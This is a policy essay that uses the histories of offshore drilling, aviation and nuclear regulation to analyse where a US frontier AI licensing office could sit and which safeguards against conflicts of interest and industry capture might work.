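The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into three.

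A presidential commission attributed the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission also concluded that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* that the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

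The political scientist Carrigan gives a more complicated account in *Reform in Real Time*. MMS's revenue staff worked in Colorado and its offshore staff near the Gulf. Before the spill, Congress mostly complained that the two groups shared too little information to collect all the money oil companies owed. None of the reform bills from those years proposed breaking up the agency.

The split also changed less than it seemed to. It put leasing and safety staff, who had worked closely together, into separate bureaus, but the bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system. A task force identified 49 ways they still depended on each other, and one official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems.

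Carrigan's evidence about how the staff worked is strong, but it doesn't fully rebut Graham's argument, because a secretary can put revenue ahead of safety even if the people responsible for each work a thousand miles apart.

Congress also pushed MMS towards drilling. In 1995 it passed a law that waived royalties on many deep-water leases. MMS staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation from 1982 to 1995, but at only one from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. The agency's funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deep-water drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers. Graham said regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules, as KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission* (2011) reports. A separate safety agency with the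 same budget would probably have been outmatched too.

The new rules after the spill probably improved safety more than the reorganization did. One rule made companies adopt formal plans for managing hazards. MMS had been discussing such plans with the industry since the early 1990s.

A regulator also has a conflict of interest when it investigates a disaster in the industry it oversees. MMS's immediate successor and the Coast Guard ran an early official inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon blowout and mainly blamed the companies. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, objected in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011). An AI licensing office should therefore not be the only body that investigates a disaster involving a model it approved.

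### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, so its work resembles licensing frontier AI. The 1958 law that created the agency required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed all 110 people on board. The FAA must still "encourage" aviation's development.

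Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA's formal dual mission to promote and regulate aviation had ended more than 20 years earlier.

Delegation explains more of what went wrong with the 737 MAX than the FAA's promotion of the industry does. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it cannot hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit of these employees. The unit had about 1,500 people when the MAX was in development, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

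Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to know agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

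The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. By contrast, an expert panel chosen by the transportation secretary had found the certification system broadly sound in January 2020. The committee and the panel both accept that the FAA needs to delegate some of its work, but they disagree about how well it supervised Boeing.

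After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came before the fix was ready. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft without a new law, but it waited until many other countries had done so.

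Congress had also encouraged delegation, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash, but it restricted the practice in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and Boeing faces penalties for interfering with their work.

The private assessors that developers would hire under the July FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's unit, because they would not be the developers' employees. But Commerce would still need enough experts to repeat some of the assessors' tests. It would also need prompt notice of late changes to a model, since an assessment of an earlier version could miss a new capability, much as the FAA missed the change to MCAS.

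### Regulators without a dual mission

Independence does not prevent capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission created in 1938, decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start major scheduled airlines and granted none, which protected existing airlines from competition. The board's statute also required it to promote air travel, so it is an imperfect example of a regulator separated from promotion. But it shows that capture can lead to too many refusals as well as too many approvals. An AI agency could similarly protect the present frontier companies by refusing licenses to new competitors.

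The NRC's critics have accused it of both faults. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, says the NRC gave way to industry for nearly 20 years and let serious safety problems fester. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, complains that the NRC's incentives take no account of society's need for cheap, clean power. Both complaints could be true. Officials who are slow to approve a new reactor may also be slow to order costly repairs at an old one, because the owner will fight them and it is easiest to leave things as they are. An AI agency with the same habit would be slow to license new models and lenient with those already in use.

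Despite its caution, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Most of these reactors already had construction permits from the 1970s.

Congress can also pressure a separate regulator. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened the NRC with deep budget cuts, and the agency then relaxed parts of its oversight. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* calls this period the NRC's "near-death experience". It finds that the current reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warns that badly targeted changes could damage the NRC's independence and public confidence.

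These histories suggest that having one agency both promote and license an industry does harm, especially to safety research and to openness about bad results. The AEC's breeder reactor permit is the clearest example of the effect on an individual approval. The evidence that separating the two roles improves safety soon afterwards is weaker, because the new agency often keeps the old one's staff, budget and habits.

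### What each candidate would have to protect

| Home | What it promotes or depends on | Lowest official in charge of both |
|---|---|---|
| New Commerce office or BIS | American AI exports | Commerce secretary |
| Energy Department | Research with AI developers, and data centres on its land | Energy secretary |
| Homeland Security | Companies' willingness to report security flaws | CISA's director |
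| White House group | The president's policy on American AI leadership | President |
| New agency | Possibly fees, but no promotional mission unless Congress adds one | The agency's own leaders, if it charges fees |
| Private body under the SEC | Fees from about five companies | The body's board |

Commerce has a direct conflict of interest because it promotes the AI industry. An executive order of July 2025 told the department to create an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package, including chips, data centres and AI models. Commerce chooses which packages the government will support, and the companies offering them can get diplomatic help and access to federal loans.

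Suppose the developer whose model can break into well-defended networks belongs to one of these groups, and the commerce secretary has just announced a large sale to an allied government. If the department refuses to license the model, the package may lose its main product. The secretary would be in much the same position as Strauss, who publicly committed himself to a project before his agency had finished judging it.

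Commerce's export-control staff once worked in the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. Congress ordered a separation, and in 1987 the department opened the bureau that later became BIS. Commerce could separate a licensing office from the export programme's staff in a similar way. But both would still answer to the secretary, and the White House could overrule them, as its decision to allow chip sales to China shows.

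The Energy Department's position is closer to the AEC's. The department has Genesis Mission partnerships with AI developers, and in July 2025 it selected four of its own sites for private AI data centres. The AEC's record suggests that the main danger may be officials gradually moving money from model testing to more exciting research. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the tests separately and forbidding the department to move the money.

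Homeland Security has less to promote, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, might hesitate to punish a company that volunteers useful information about flaws. A new agency would start with the fewest conflicts of interest, though Congress could later give it a duty to support innovation.

Dependence on fees can influence a private body even when membership is compulsory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, uses the FDA as an example. The agency negotiates its fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends them and whether it meets deadlines. The institute cites an estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, but that figure probably covers only drug reviews, since fees provide nearly half of the whole agency's budget. Companies regularly get to discuss the regulator's performance, an opportunity the public mostly lacks.

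An AI standards body should not lobby for its members, given what happened in the offshore oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute promoted drilling while its technical committees wrote safety standards, and the presidential commission considered the institute compromised, according to ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*. The institute had also resisted mandatory hazard-management plans for years, Safety+Health reports.

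Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared an industry-led certification scheme with a security regulator in the Commerce Department. They expected voluntary certification to have weaker standards and less consistent compliance, though the industry's technical knowledge might make its rules more practical. They based these judgments on interviews and seven existing regimes, not on measured results for AI companies.

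### Which safeguards could help

The simplest remedy is to give testers a separate reporting line. This protects them from colleagues who want a product approved, but not from a superior who oversees both groups. After the Gulf oil spill, the presidential commission's chairmen complained that the reorganized bureau's safety and leasing staff still reported to the same official, according to ENR.

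Publishing test results looks more useful. In 1957 Congress made the AEC publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings on every application. The AEC disliked these measures but accepted them because they were part of an insurance bill that it and the industry badly wanted. AI developers want Congress to override state AI laws, which gives lawmakers similar bargaining power.

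The 1957 law covered the advisers' reports on applications but not the AEC's own research, so the agency could still keep quiet about the cooling tests in 1971. An AI law should set a deadline for publishing all safety findings that bear on a licence, with dangerous details removed. It should also protect scientists who publicly disagree with the agency. In 1969 two scientists at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued that the agency's radiation limits could cause thousands of extra cancer cases. Most specialists thought they had exaggerated, but by June 1971 the AEC had proposed cutting permitted releases from plants by a factor of about 100.

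Inspectors general can help with a different problem, which is misconduct inside federal departments. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that MMS employees in a royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But the programme did not regulate drilling, and the reports did little to prepare MMS for a deep-water blowout. An inspector general for AI would need technical staff to tell whether officials had ignored a bad test result. Inspectors general also have limited job security. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

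Limits on moving between regulator and industry have a bigger drawback, because strict limits make it harder to hire good people, especially in a field with about five main employers. But the AI Now Institute points out that Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. Officials who hope for such a job have a reason to avoid offending future employers. Federal law already bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but it often lets them take a job at that company. Congress could add a one-year ban on working for any company whose licence application an official had decided, and pay the official a salary during that year.

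Court review usually helps companies more than it helps the public. After the Gulf spill, a federal judge blocked the first moratorium on deep-water drilling, struck down a safety notice because officials had skipped public comment, and ordered the agency to respond to drilling applications. Companies could sue because delays cost them money.

To challenge an approval in court, opponents have to show that it harms them personally. Environmental groups did so in 1971, when a court ruled that the AEC had read too narrowly its duty to consider the environmental effects of plants such as Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. But in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors could not challenge the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, because they had not shown that the rules injured them. People who fear a newly licensed AI model would probably have the same difficulty until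 someone used it to harm them.

A licensing official would therefore expect a lawsuit after refusing a model but rarely after approving one. Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show an injury, but it could let the government's own testers formally object to an approval and require the licensing official to publish an answer before the model's release.
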